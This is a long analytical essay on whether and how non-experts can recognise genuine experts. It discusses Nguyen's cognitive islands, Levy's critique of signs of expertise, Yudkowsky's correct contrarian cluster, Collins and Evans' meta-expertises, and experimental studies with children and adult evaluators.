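A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with the sound expert, who is right 90% of the time, on 66% of questions. They are both right on 63% (0.7 × 0.9) and both wrong on 3% (0.3 × 0.1). She can recognise the expert fairly well, even though she knows much less. A judge who can only guess learns nothing from the comparison, and one whose beliefs are mostly false does worse than chance because she counts the expert's right answers as mistakes.

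### Fields with no outside test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks how people like the judge who is right only 30% of the time could find out that they had gone wrong. His answer depends on the field.

Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an ordinary adult can judge, as car repair does. He can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says, but planes rarely crash, so he trusts the profession and the licences it awards. He calls other fields "subtle", such as number theory, where he cannot tell a good proof from machine-generated garbage.

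Outsiders can sometimes check a subtle field through an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a "cognitive island". He thinks morality and art are likely examples, and perhaps philosophy.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless because people who need moral advice can't tell who would give good advice, and people who can tell don't need any. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. He imagines an academic adviser, Scott, who keeps challenging his opinions with new arguments. After thinking them over, Nguyen usually finds them better than his own, so he has reason to believe that Scott knows more. It takes less knowledge to recognise a good argument than to think of one. So even on an island, a person who knows something can recognise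 an expert who knows more.

The same process can also go wrong without anyone noticing. A racist looking for moral guidance will probably choose a more fanatical racist, whose arguments will seem excellent to him. Each conversation will make him surer of his views and of his adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it doesn't require laziness or bad faith. The racist is doing what Nguyen did with Scott, but from a bad starting point. He and Nguyen can't settle their disagreement by asking an expert they both accept, because they would choose different experts. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that morality has no independent test of people's judgment in the way that an eye exam tests their sight.

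People who can't recognise experts might instead listen to everybody. Nguyen reports that Bert Baumgaertner tried this in computer models, and that it helped only when he assumed that confident people are more likely to be right. Without that assumption, it spread whichever beliefs people already held most firmly.

Surgery and engineering aren't islands for Joan, because she will find out whether her back hurts and whether the crack gets wider. Macroeconomics may be closer to one, since Nguyen suspects that it is subtle. His argument therefore suggests that knowing a field is more useful for judging its experts when outsiders can't see the results. A layperson may then have nothing else to go on, though she may do well without that knowledge where anyone can see the results.

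### The king and the dairy farmer

Even in a field with visible results, people may not recognise an expert in time. John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* gives an example from 1774, when smallpox was spreading in England and France. Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer in Dorset, had already had cowpox, which dairy farmers knew protected people from smallpox. He scratched the arms of his wife and two children and wiped pus from an infected cow on the scratches. They never caught smallpox, but Louis XV of France died of it on May 10 that year.

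Wentworth argues that the king couldn't have saved himself by offering a reward. Jesty would have competed with many faith healers and sellers of useless remedies, and the leading doctors would probably have warned the king against him. Wentworth thinks the same problem arises wherever outsiders find performance hard to judge and many people claim to be experts. He believes that companies without a software engineer among their founders usually produce bad software, because nobody there can tell which engineers are good. Training as an expert doesn't easily solve the problem either, since quacks also offer lessons.

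The easiest remedy he suggests is to read a little about several points of view, because judging which of several experts is right often takes less work than finding the answer from scratch. He says a single comic strip about passwords is enough to expose a surprising number of bad security experts, though not to tell the best from the mediocre. He also suggests looking for people who have something to lose, as Jesty did, and for hobbyists, whose opinions don't depend on money. But he thinks many bad experts would pass these tests, and that nothing fully replaces becoming an expert oneself. His final advice is to practise the skill, collect data and run trials.

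The story supports Wentworth's view less than he thinks. A sincere faith healer would treat his own family too, so the risk Jesty took is better evidence of his honesty than of his competence. The story is also a problem for Socrates' view, because the king's doctors had the best medical training of their time and, by Wentworth's account, would have rejected the right man. The useful evidence was a count of how many people who had had cowpox later caught smallpox. Someone with no medical training could have counted them, if he had thought of it and started early enough.

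Readers of the essay also raised doubts. One suggested that a skill for recognising skill would probably be easier to learn than all the skills one might want to recognise, as Critias hoped. Another described how a colour-blind man could test whether a friend can tell red from green. He holds two balls that look identical to him but that she says are red and green. He hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If she couldn't tell them apart, her chance of getting ten answers in a row right would be 1 in 1,024.

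So a person can sometimes test for knowledge that he doesn't have and couldn't acquire. But the colour-blind man finds out only that his friend can see a difference. He still doesn't know which ball is red, so Socrates could say he has learned that she knows something but not what she knows. Joan could run a similar test by showing an engineer the same photographs of her wall twice, some months apart, among pictures of other walls. She would have a reason to doubt him if his verdicts differed, but if they matched, he might only have made the same mistake twice.

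### Levy's case against the signs

Neil Levy's *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* is the most direct attack on Goldman's list. Levy agrees that Goldman's signs are associated with expertise and that people already use them. But he thinks they can't help a layperson who doesn't know whom to trust, or one who already trusts the wrong people, and that we can't use them to show that one person is trusting well and another badly. He goes through the signs one at a time, mostly with public disputes in mind, such as the one over climate change.

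Levy shares Guerrero's doubts about debate. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

Credentials can't settle these disputes because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaign against climate science. Opponents of Covid vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Joan could ask a higher authority which experts' credentials to respect, but she would then have to choose the authority, and people who disagree about the experts are unlikely to agree on that choice.

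Each side also accuses the other of having something to gain. Levy doesn't believe that climate scientists are as compromised as industry lobbyists, but he notes that scientists want prestige and that many depend on grants. A common reply is that anyone who refuted the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that a refutation would take years of work in many laboratories, and that the same financial and social pressures could prevent the work from starting. He thinks a layperson can't tell how much these pressures distort a field.

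Track records are hard to judge even in simple cases. If Joan's new brake pads work, she knows that her mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that she needed new ones. In harder cases, even experts can't agree on what happened. Levy cites one estimate that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another that it led to more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer in richer countries. But other evidence suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. Levy doubts that a layperson can judge who made good predictions about a past recession when experts can't agree on how many people it killed.

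The agreement of other experts looks more promising, because anyone can find out that nearly all climate scientists agree. But shrewd opponents attribute this agreement to scientists copying each other or being afraid to disagree. Joan can't use Goldman's formula to dismiss this charge, because she has to know how independent the experts are before she can apply it.

Levy thinks independence is especially hard to judge from outside, because good scientists constantly depend on each other. Co-authors usually can't repeat each other's work. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and probably ignores whole lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The right amount of reliance also differs between fields, and an outsider doesn't know what it is in glaciology or computational linguistics. Many laypeople believe scientists should hardly ever defer to one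 another, so normal science can look corrupt to them. Counting citations doesn't solve the problem, because scientists tend to cite the people their community takes seriously.

Levy compares the layperson to an expert who pronounces on somebody else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A virologist who knows how viruses evolve usually lacks the training to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs, so we shouldn't rely on her verdict if she reaches it by weighing the evidence herself. Levy argues that a layperson who settles a dispute between experts does the same thing with even less training. Laypeople can't easily tell which experts are trespassing, either. Brennan counts William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change, as a trespasser, but Levy points out that climate science uses a great deal of physics.

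### Extending trust

Levy thinks people use the signs to extend trust they already have. Joan trusts a university, so she trusts a surgeon who trained there. She trusts a newspaper, so she trusts the economist it interviews. Her distrust spreads in the same way, from a company to the researchers it pays. This is usually sensible, and Levy thinks people gain knowledge this way. But if Joan started by trusting the wrong institutions, the same habits would lead her to the wrong experts.

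Levy gives the example of Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers. Few people in either audience check experts' credentials. They notice an introduction or a caption that mentions the expert's position, and they trust the outlet to have chosen well. Levy thinks both audiences are responding rationally to the information in front of them. People who reject climate science have usually trusted unreliable sources to choose experts for them, so checking credentials more carefully wouldn't help.

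If Levy is right, people who trust the right experts may be no better at judging than anyone else. They may have grown up among people who trusted reliable institutions. He therefore sees little point in teaching laypeople to use the signs of expertise and would rather make those signs more reliable. When cities grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, societies developed food laws, trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants similar arrangements for information, though he admits they could give governments or companies too much power.

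### Ordinary choices and organised disputes

Most of Levy's examples are disputes that have gone on for years, some of them because people have paid to keep them going. He says that when a track record is easy to understand, the dispute tends to end, so his examples underrepresent the cases where the signs work. If the signs settled 80 of every 100 disagreements among experts, philosophers would still be arguing about the other 20, where the signs would look useless. Joan's choice between two surgeons is probably more like one of the 80, because no industry has spent years making one of them look better than he is.

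Levy also sets a high standard by asking whether the signs can justify a layperson's choice. He is right that Joan can't calculate exactly how much a surgeon's fee affects his advice, but she can notice that one surgeon will earn money from the operation and the other won't. If that raised her chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 60%, it might not satisfy Levy, but it would help her and would show up in an experiment. The comparison with trespassing is also weaker here, because Joan is weighing evidence about a surgeon, while the virologist is weighing evidence about lockdowns.

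People can check some useful evidence about experts without knowing their field. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) describes Stéphane Bourgoin, whom the French media and many professionals treated for 30 years as a leading expert on serial killers. He said that he had become interested in the subject after his wife was murdered in 1976, that he had trained with the FBI, and that he had interviewed 77 killers. Investigators found that he hadn't been married in 1976, had received no special training from the FBI, and had not met the 77 killers.

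Bourgoin's career is evidence against Levy's claim that using the signs well takes expertise, but it fits Levy's account of how trust spreads. Professionals accepted Bourgoin for decades, even though they knew more about crime than the public did. Perhaps each broadcaster trusted him because the others did.

The best reply to Levy may come from Nguyen's obvious fields. Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers can see that planes stay in the air and that car repairs work. From there they can extend their trust to the engineers, and then to the physicists the engineers rely on, without having inherited the right opinions about any institution. Levy could answer that there are many steps from aeroplanes to climate models and that opponents will dispute every one. That seems right, so his argument is strong for organised disputes and for fields whose results outsiders can't see, but it doesn't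 show that the signs are useless to someone choosing a surgeon or a mechanic.

Researchers can test the view that only an expert can recognise an expert by checking whether people who know more about a field choose more accurately between its experts. Nurses, for example, should be better than accountants at choosing surgeons but worse at choosing tax advisers. In its strictest form, the view implies that people who know nothing about a field will do no better than chance. People who choose well in several fields should do so because they know something about each one, so the pattern should disappear when researchers compare people with equal knowledge. If Socrates was right to give a general skill a smaller role, some differences would remain, but only among people who knew the subject.

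Levy's account leads to a different prediction because he thinks whom a person trusted first matters most. The same universities and academies vouch for doctors, economists and engineers, so someone who trusts those institutions could choose well in all three fields and seem to have a general skill, even if she knew little about any of the fields and had no special talent for judging people. To test this, researchers would have to hide where the experts had trained and worked, and see whether she still chose well.

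## One general ability for being right, or several separate ones

Joan may be good at choosing surgeons and economists because she is good at working out what is true in general. If so, her opinions on unrelated subjects should tend to be right too, and someone deciding whether to trust her judgement of surgeons could look at those opinions.

### The correct contrarian cluster

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about how to reason well, proposed a way of finding such people. He started from a guess that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He couldn't cite an experiment that showed this, but he suspected that some people have a lasting willingness to reject accepted opinion, which he called a general contrarian factor. He said there would be no such factor if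 unorthodox opinions fell into separate groups and people who held opinions from one group were no more likely than anyone else to hold opinions from another.

People can arrive at the same unorthodox opinion in different ways. Yudkowsky's example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. A careful person might accept it after learning some of the physics and deciding not to trust the physicists who mock it. Someone else might accept it because he likes the idea of a world where Jesus is Batman. Yudkowsky expected the first person to be right about other disputed questions and the second to believe in homeopathy. The correct contrarian cluster consists of people who, like the first, reject accepted opinion and turn out to be right.

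To find the cluster, Yudkowsky would write a long list of unorthodox opinions, poll ten thousand members of the intelligentsia and see which opinions went together. The poll alone wouldn't show which group was right, so he chose as anchors three questions whose answers he thought he already knew. His answers were that there is no god, that the many-worlds interpretation is correct, and that philosophical zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness, are impossible. He thought easier questions, such as whether natural selection happens, wouldn't pick out the people he wanted.

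He could then use the cluster to judge open questions. Suppose people who gave his answers to all three anchors were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, which most physicists dismiss. Yudkowsky would take that as a reason to reconsider cold fusion. Or someone could ask a thousand economists whether many-worlds is correct and see whether those who said yes made different forecasts from the rest. Yudkowsky had never heard of such a survey, and he preferred to examine the arguments directly where he could.

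Yudkowsky argues that a scientist who understood why careful use of evidence works would use evidence carefully on every subject. He compares scientists who believe nonsense outside the laboratory to an apprentice shepherd who can count sheep but not apples, and who probably never understood counting. The comparison has some force, but counting apples requires no knowledge of apples, whereas even a very good reasoner has to know the evidence on diet to weigh it.

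### A general factor of correctness

A blogger who returned to the idea in 2015 asked whether there is a general factor of correctness, meaning that people who are right about some disputed questions tend to be right about unrelated ones. His example was the settlement of the Americas. Archaeologists used to think the Clovis people arrived first, but it now seems likely that others got there before them. He suggested, only half joking, that if the general factor exists, economists who accepted the earlier settlement while it was still a fringe opinion should also be better at economics than their colleagues.

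He also described four ways in which a study could seem to find this factor and mislead everyone.

People can score well in every field just by agreeing with the experts, which shows no ability to improve on expert opinion. He therefore wanted to score people only where they disagreed with the consensus, adding points for right answers and subtracting them for wrong ones.

The factor might also simply be intelligence or education. Readers objected that very clever people believe foolish things. Isaac Newton was obsessed with alchemy, and the chemist Linus Pauling had extravagant hopes for vitamin C. The blogger suspected that people remember such cases because they are striking. Similarly, mathematical and verbal ability are correlated in the population as a whole, even though people can easily think of a brilliant mathematician who is bad with words.

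A few very poor reasoners could produce the whole correlation between people's scores in different fields. Suppose 100 people each answer twenty hard yes-or-no questions in archaeology and twenty in economics. Ninety of them have a 60% chance of being right on any question in either field. The other ten believe every conspiracy theory they hear and have only a 20% chance. The group's archaeology and economics scores will correlate at about 0.55, which looks like strong evidence of a general ability, but the expected correlation among the ninety is zero. Such a result would help Joan avoid bad advisers but not choose between two sensible ones.

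Finally, the factor might just be calibration. If Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the Greek economy will collapse and Bob, with the same information, says 80%, perhaps one of them is just a little too confident or too cautious. If Bob says 10%, they seem to disagree about Greece. The blogger wasn't sure whether the two cases really differed. But he thought psychologists already knew that people differ in calibration and can improve it with practice, so the finding wouldn't be new.

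He tried a rough test with data from a survey of readers of LessWrong, the website where Yudkowsky's essay appeared, using a measure of calibration he made up. Better calibration correlated weakly with higher IQ (0.14), belief in global warming (0.13) and support for immigration (0.06). The correlations with opinions did not depend on IQ.

These correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which is 2% for IQ, 1.7% for global warming and 0.4% for immigration. If the scores follow bell curves, then of 100 people with above-median calibration, about 54 would have an above-median belief in global warming, compared with 50 by chance. The survey also compared calibration with single opinions, some of which, such as support for immigration, depend partly on values. It did not compare accuracy in one field with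 accuracy in another. The blogger found forecasting tournaments more intriguing because some people in them kept beating everyone else, though so far only on international affairs.

### Doubtful anchors, luck and copying

Yudkowsky's method depends on his anchors being right. *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* defends him but describes the criticism of his certainty about many-worlds as potentially the strongest one. If an anchor is wrong, the poll will pick out people who share Yudkowsky's mistake. Even if each of three unrelated anchors had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 51%. Yudkowsky saw that his anchors had more in common with one another than with a subject like diet. He could add more varied ones, such as the worthlessness of Rorschach ink blot tests, but he would be less sure of them.

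People can also easily mistake agreement with themselves for correctness. In *Look for Lone Correct Contrarians*, Gram_Stone (2016) described finding an Amazon reviewer who had reached many "correct contrarian conclusions" about nuclear power, intelligence and other subjects. Gram_Stone wrote to tell the reviewer about a whole culture of such people, and the reviewer replied, having already bought a book of Yudkowsky's essays on a friend's recommendation. Gram_Stone had compared the reviewer's opinions only with Gram_Stone's own. This is Kitcher's direct calibration, which works only if the judge is already right.

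Some people will be right by luck. Aristotle suggested that there was a continent around the South Pole. In 1814, after many voyages had found nothing there, the explorer Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea. A reader of the 2015 essay pointed out that Flinders had much better reasons for his false belief than Aristotle had for his true one. True beliefs are still more likely than false ones to come from good evidence, so a single success is weak evidence of good judgment.

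A large poll makes the problem worse. Suppose the experts are right about nine in ten disputed yes-or-no questions, and ten thousand people each pick ten questions at random on which to disagree with them. On average, each person will be right once. The chance of being right at least five times is about 1 in 600, so about sixteen of the ten thousand will do so by chance. Their next disagreement with the experts will still have only a 10% chance of being right. Researchers would have to test the sixteen again on new questions before concluding that any of them had skill.

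Opinions can also cluster because people copy one another. In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden imagines a large population answering unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some people think for themselves, and each has the same chance of getting any question right. The rest choose an opinion leader at random and copy all of that person's answers. Suppose there are ten questions and 10,000 independent thinkers, each with a 60% chance of getting any question right. About 60 of them will get everything right, while only about 40 will give any particular set of answers with one mistake. So a small cluster forms around the truth, while every other cluster consists of some leader's followers.

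Hedden uses the model to argue against the philosophers Michael Huemer and Hrishikesh Joshi, who find it suspicious when people's opinions on unrelated political questions cluster. In his model, people who learn that they belong to a cluster should become more confident that they are right about everything, because anyone who is right about everything almost certainly belongs to one.

But everyone in the model is equally good at finding the truth. The 60 people who got everything right were lucky, and each has the same 60% chance as anybody else of getting the next question right. Yudkowsky could therefore find a real cluster of correct people even if there were no general factor.

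Followers would mislead him further. If a popular leader happened to get all the anchors right and also believed in cold fusion, the poll might find two thousand people who passed the test and believed in cold fusion. They would look like good judges but, like the followers of Goldman's guru, would add nothing to the leader's own opinion. Hedden suggests that it may be possible to spot followers because they should all give exactly the same answers, whereas independent thinkers who cluster around the truth should have many near misses around them. He adds that this wouldn't work if followers copied most but not all of their leader's beliefs.

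### When being right depends on whom one believes

Even a perfect measure of correctness would not measure how well people judge experts. A physicist may be right about quantum mechanics because she did the mathematics herself, without having to judge any experts. And someone who chose the best available expert on the South Pole in 1814 would probably still have ended up with a false belief.

Being right depends on choosing whom to believe only when people can't settle the question themselves. Few economists can date a stone tool, so an economist who was right about the first Americans had probably trusted the right archaeologists. This makes the example more relevant to Joan than it first seems. A reader asked Yudkowsky how many-worlds could be an anchor for people who didn't understand the mathematics. He replied that they could do the mathematics or choose the right physicists to trust,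 and that whoever ran the poll shouldn't decide in advance how they found the truth. That is reasonable if the aim is to find people who are right, but a study of how people judge experts would have to separate working out the answer from trusting the right experts. It could ask questions that no participant can answer alone and provide only information about the experts.

The blogger wanted to exclude agreement with the consensus because he was looking for people who could do better than the experts. Joan only wants to find the experts, so someone who can reliably find out what most of them think, and tell a real consensus from a fake one, already has much of the skill she needs.

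### Five ways of judging an expert

In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2007) divide the judging of experts into five kinds, which they call meta-expertises. The five kinds depend on different sorts of experience.

Everybody learns ubiquitous discrimination by living in a society. People use it to judge politicians and salesmen by their manner and by whether their remarks are consistent. Local discrimination comes from knowing particular people or places. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) gives the example of people living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England, who doubted its spokesmen's reassurances because they knew the plant had been less than open in the past.

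Technical connoisseurship is the judgement of an experienced user or customer, such as an architect who can tell whether a builder has laid tiles properly without having laid any herself. Downward discrimination is the ability to recognise people who know less than oneself. For example, a protester once argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists used radioactive markers to develop them, and people who know very little science can see the mistake. Referred expertise comes from experience in a different field. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's summary of the book, gives the example of a physicist who runs a telescope project.

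If this list is right, Joan could be good at some kinds of judgement and bad at others. Ubiquitous discrimination is the only kind that everyone can use in every field, and Collins and colleagues consider it too unreliable to contribute to a technical debate. The people near Sellafield had much better evidence about Sellafield, but it would not have helped them choose a surgeon. Scientists rely on local knowledge too. Gravitational-wave researchers judge one another's results partly by the experimenters' past failures, personality and nationality, and by the size and prestige of their universities. Collins and colleagues think people learn to judge this way only by becoming part of the field.

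The best candidate for a general skill is a part of referred expertise that Collins and colleagues call referred discrimination. A manager who has worked with scientists in one field will know that advocates of an approach often insist that it is simple and ready to use and that everyone else's ideas will fail, and she will know when to discount these claims. Her skill can carry over to a new field because it is about scientists rather than their science. But she acquired it by managing scientists, which Joan, a bus driver, had not done.

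Experience can also carry over between neighbouring fields. *Spot the physicist*, a book review in Physics World, discusses who should referee a paper on gravitational waves. The reviewer would prefer a physicist from another field to a sociologist who had learned to talk like a specialist, because the physicist has done physics and knows how to handle mathematics, instruments and data. This would explain why someone might judge both physicists and engineers well, but not why she would also judge economists well.

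Collins and Evans also think that different kinds of experts should be recognized by different signs. After fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their pastures, sheep farmers in Cumbria had relevant knowledge about grazing that government scientists overlooked. The farmers had no credentials and were too new to the public debate to have a track record in it. Collins and Evans prefer to ask what experience people have, though they don't think experience guarantees competence.

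The abilities may still be related. Collins and Evans classify judgements by what they require, and only measurement can show whether the same people are good at all of them.

### Separate checks on competence, honesty and content

Another case for several abilities comes from *Epistemic Vigilance*, in which Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms that protect them from false information. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust strangers not to bump into them only because everyone watches everyone else, mostly without noticing.

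A listener can check whether a speaker knows the truth, whether she intends to share it, and whether what she says is plausible in itself. These checks can have different results. You might trust a friend about Japanese prints, but trust her less when she is selling you one. She knows just as much about prints as before, but her motives have changed.

The check on content depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor, but you will notice the conflict only if you know doctors train for many years. Joan would catch a false claim about buses more easily than one about vertebrae. Her check on motives might carry over better from one subject to another, since a surgeon and a mortgage broker can both earn money from a customer's decision.

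People may also check more carefully when they care about the answer. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, people read statements supposedly about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal showing whether each was true. If something distracted them from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe what they hear first and check it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. The effect disappeared in similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". So Joan might judge surgeons carefully because her back hurts, and economists carelessly because she finds interest rates boring. Her results would then differ between fields even if she had the same ability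 in both.

Sperber and colleagues accept that checking a speaker separately on every topic takes effort, and that people often rely on a general impression instead. They cite a study in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This suggests that people form such impressions quickly, but it doesn't show how accurate the impressions are.

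Even if people check an expert's competence and honesty separately, a general impression of the expert can spread a mistake in one judgment to the other. *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* describes an experiment in which adults read about a doctor, a mechanic and a financial adviser. Participants thought that experts who had made a mistake were less moral, even though the texts made clear that they had examined the problem carefully. They also thought that experts who were working for profit were less competent.

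The strongest evidence that the checks are separate comes from the ages at which they develop. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind speaker over a malicious one. Children did not understand that what a liar told them was false until they were four. At about the same age they began to recognise lies told with intent to deceive, and they kept improving over the next two years. This suggests that vigilance has several parts, though adults who are good at one part may still tend to be good at the others.

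### What children expect an expert to know

Psychologists have also studied whether children think someone who is right about one subject will be right about others. In *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, Koenig and Jaswal introduced three- and four-year-olds to two speakers, one of whom was an expert on dogs. According to the summary in *Expertise in unexpected places*, children believed the expert about an unfamiliar breed of dog but didn't expect the expertise to extend to unrelated subjects.

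Children seem to treat incompetence as more general than competence. Hermes and colleagues (2018) cite the same work as evidence that children prefer a competent speaker outside her own subject only when the alternative is someone incompetent, and tend to show no preference when they know nothing about the alternative. Children would be right to do this if the general factor of correctness came mostly from very poor reasoners.

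Young children don't always separate kinds of expertise the way an adult would. Sobel and Corriveau (2010), in *Children Monitor Individuals' Expertise for Word Learning*, found that four-year-olds accepted names for objects from people who had correctly predicted the objects' hidden internal properties. Correct predictions about external properties did not have this effect, and three-year-olds chose at random in both cases. By second grade, according to Danovitch and Keil, children choose different advisers for moral and scientific problems.

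Children also use at least one sign that doesn't depend on the subject. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, showed two puppets to children aged four to eleven. One puppet said that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is certainly true but uninformative. The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which the children couldn't check because the researchers had made up the word. Even four-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the puppet that said more. Other children heard the more informative puppet make plainly false claims, and they preferred the one that stated the obvious. Choosing the more informative speaker makes sense when neither has a track record, but it would also favour a quack who invents plenty of detail.

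These experiments show that children think experts know about particular subjects, but it doesn't follow that the skill of judging experts is itself specific to a subject. A child who realises that a dog expert may know nothing about engines has learned something she can apply in every field. To find out whether the skill is general, researchers would have to test the same children on several subjects.

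The usual tests may make it difficult to tell whether children have one general ability to judge speakers or several separate ones. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* describes research in which the same participants gave inconsistent answers in similar tasks, and even in the same task at different times. Children's choices sometimes changed with the order of the questions, or because a child wanted to be silly. A score that doesn't predict how a child will do on the same test a week later can't predict much about how she will judge speakers on another subject.

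### What each side predicts

If there is one ability, people who are good at judging surgeons should also tend to be good at judging economists and engineers. This should hold among people of equal intelligence, education and knowledge of the fields, and also when researchers leave out the worst judges. If there are several abilities, how strongly scores on two tests correlate should depend on what people have to detect in each.

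An overall score for each field can't show whether people rely on one ability or several. Suppose a person's score for judging surgeons is the sum of three skills: checking motives, checking competence and knowing about surgery. Their score for judging economists is the sum of the first two skills and knowing about economics. If all four skills are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, scores in the two fields will correlate at 0.67, even though no single ability lies behind them. Researchers would need to test separately how well people check motives and competence in each field.

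| Two tests that the same people take | If there is one ability | If the checks are separate | If only knowledge of the field matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting dishonest surgeons and dishonest economists | Positive correlation | Positive correlation | Near zero |
| Spotting dishonest surgeons and incompetent surgeons | Positive correlation | Near zero | Positive correlation |
| Spotting dishonest surgeons and incompetent economists | Positive correlation | Near zero | Near zero |

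The last column assumes that people who know about surgery are no more likely than others to know about economics. The bottom row is the best test of a single ability, because its two tests differ in both field and kind of check. If the correlation in that row were weak but real, and those in the other rows were stronger, people would probably have a modest general ability and several narrower ones.

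## How well laypeople pick the better-informed person

If only experts can recognise experts, people who know little about a subject should do little better than guessing when asked which of two others knows more about it. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, gave people this task. They could mark the answers because they had already tested how much the others knew.

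Their first experiment had 100 participants, called informants. Each informant chose the two subjects they felt they knew best from a list of 30, which included biology, video games and the World Cup, and got two more at random. For each of these four subjects, they wrote short descriptions of 12 pictures, adding any specific knowledge they had, and answered 30 four-option trivia questions. The researchers used the trivia scores to measure how much each informant knew.

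In the second experiment, 160 new participants, the evaluators, saw some of the pictures with descriptions by two informants, identified only by letters such as A and B. They judged which informant had done better on the questions. Each evaluator made 32 of these judgments, eight in each of four subjects, and read one, three, six or twelve descriptions by each informant. The evaluators also took the trivia tests, so the researchers could check whether knowing a subject helped.

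Evaluators who read one description by each informant, typically about seven words long, chose correctly 65% of the time. With twelve descriptions, they chose correctly 74% of the time. They could not have been expected to reach 100%, because 30 questions measure knowledge imperfectly. Bower and colleagues calculated that a person who saw both informants' results on half of the questions could predict who would do better on the other half only 79% of the time, and they treat this as a ceiling. The true ceiling is probably a little higher, since scores on all 30 questions depend less on luck than scores on 15. Still, twelve descriptions brought evaluators most of the way from chance to the ceiling.

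Evaluators who knew more chose slightly better. The correlation between their own trivia scores and their accuracy was 0.23, so differences in knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The true relationship may be stronger, because 32 choices give only a rough measure of each person's accuracy. But the correlation compares different people, and those with high trivia scores may also have been more intelligent or tried harder. A better test would compare each evaluator's accuracy in the subjects she knew well with her accuracy in the others.

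### True and false details

The evaluators could do so well because knowledgeable informants gave more specific details, and evaluators at every level of knowledge tended to choose the informant who gave more of them. A separate group of raters counted the details. They counted the name of the actor in a picture, for example, but not his long hair, which anyone could see. Informants who got more than 90% of the questions right gave about three times as many details per description as those who got less than half right, and the correlation between knowledge and number of details was 0.45. There was no good evidence that more knowledgeable informants wrote more words.

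Some evaluators did not notice when an informant's details were wrong. One informant correctly identified the novelist Stephen King in a picture but added that he wrote *Jurassic Park*, which is by Michael Crichton. The other informant also named King, and scored higher on the questions. An evaluator who spotted the mistake had a reason to choose the second informant, but to anyone else the first would have seemed to know more.

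Bower and colleagues fitted one equation to the relationship between the details and the informants' knowledge, and another to the evaluators' choices. The table uses their estimates to show how one extra detail changes the odds in an informant's favour.

| | One more true detail | One more false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the informant really knows more | × 1.25 | × 0.96 |
| Odds that an evaluator who got 50% of the trivia right chooses the informant | × 1.38 | × 1.15 |
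| The same for an evaluator who got 75% right | × 1.38 | × 1.05 |
| The same for an evaluator who got 90% right | × 1.38 | × 1.00 |

False details were almost useless for judging how much an informant knew. They suggested that the informant knew something about the subject but had also got something wrong, and the two roughly cancelled out. The most knowledgeable evaluators gave false details little or no weight, while the least knowledgeable gave informants credit for them, though less than for true ones.

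These results are hard to reconcile with the strict version of Socrates' view. Evaluators who knew less still followed a sign of knowledge that worked, the number of details, which they could count without knowing the subject. They weren't completely ignorant, though, since someone who gets half of a set of four-option questions right probably knows about a third of the answers and guesses the rest. The results are also hard to reconcile with Levy's view that people mostly extend trust they already have in institutions, because the evaluators chose well without seeing any names, universities or employers.

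But the weaker claim that knowledge improves judgement has real support, and knowledge matters most when somebody is trying to deceive. Suppose a quack gives seven invented details and an honest informant gives three true ones. If the equation still held, an evaluator who got half of the trivia right would find them about equally convincing, and one who got 90% right would choose the honest informant about 72% of the time. These estimates go well beyond the data, in which only 14% of the details were false and the informants had no reason to lie. Bower and colleagues consider the small number of false details a limitation of their study.

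### From trivia to surgery

Trivia questions are a poor test of whether people can pick a good surgeon. Naming a film star in a picture is almost the same task as answering questions about films, but a surgeon can know the name of every bone and still be bad at deciding when to operate. Watson's definition of expertise requires deep understanding, so many of the best informants might not count as experts.

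The pairs were also easier to judge than Joan's two surgeons. A pair could consist of a basketball fan and someone assigned basketball at random, and evaluators did better when the gap in knowledge was large. Both of Joan's surgeons could talk for an hour in true and specific detail. The study is therefore better evidence that people can tell whether someone knows a subject at all than that they can choose between two specialists.

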